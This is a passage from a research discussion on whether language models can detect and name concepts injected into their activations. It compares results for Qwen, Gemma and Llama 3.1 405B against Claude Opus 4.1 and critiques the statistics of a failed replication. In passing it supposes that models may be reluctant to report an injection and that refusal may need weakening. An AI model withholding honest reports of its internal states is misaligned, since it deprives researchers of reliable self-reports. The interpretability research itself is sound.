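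The closest available results give little support to the capability explanation. In the picture study, the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B detected 28% of injections at its best settings, while Gemma 3 27B detected 44.7%. Qwen both detected the injection and named the concept in 10% of trials, compared with 34.7% for Gemma. But the two models come from different developers, and Qwen's result covers only 50 concepts. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61.3% of injections, more than either of the other models, but almost never named the concept.

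*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post on LessWrong, reports a failure on a much larger model. None of 400 injections led to a reply that met Lindsey's criteria, and there were no false positives in 80 trials without an injection. After weak injections, the text was coherent but did not mention the concept. Strong injections made the model mention it, but the text was incoherent. The post tentatively attributes Claude's success to Anthropic's post-training combined with the scale of its largest models.

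The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The author tested only two concepts, "love" and capital letters, on a compressed version of the model, with 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt. Even with no successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%. Lederman and Mahowald found that the same model could name 4.5% of concepts at one layer, and a model with that success rate would fail 20 times in a row about 40% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B also dates from 2024, so it may be less capable than Opus 4.1 even if it is as large. Newer open models would be a fairer comparison.

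If one of them matched Opus 4.1, that would support the capability explanation without proving it, because post-training has also changed. These models' training data may also include descriptions of Lindsey's experiment. Such descriptions can't reveal whether a particular trial contains an injection, but they could make a model less reluctant to report one, or help it in the way that the document helped Qwen. If they all failed, researchers would still need to weaken refusal and try other wordings before concluding that general ability is not enough.

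In either case, the results would need to include $d'$ and $c$, and a separate score for naming the concept. Lindsey measured both detection and naming, so a model that detected injections as well as Opus 4.1 but kept answering "apple" would match it only on detection.
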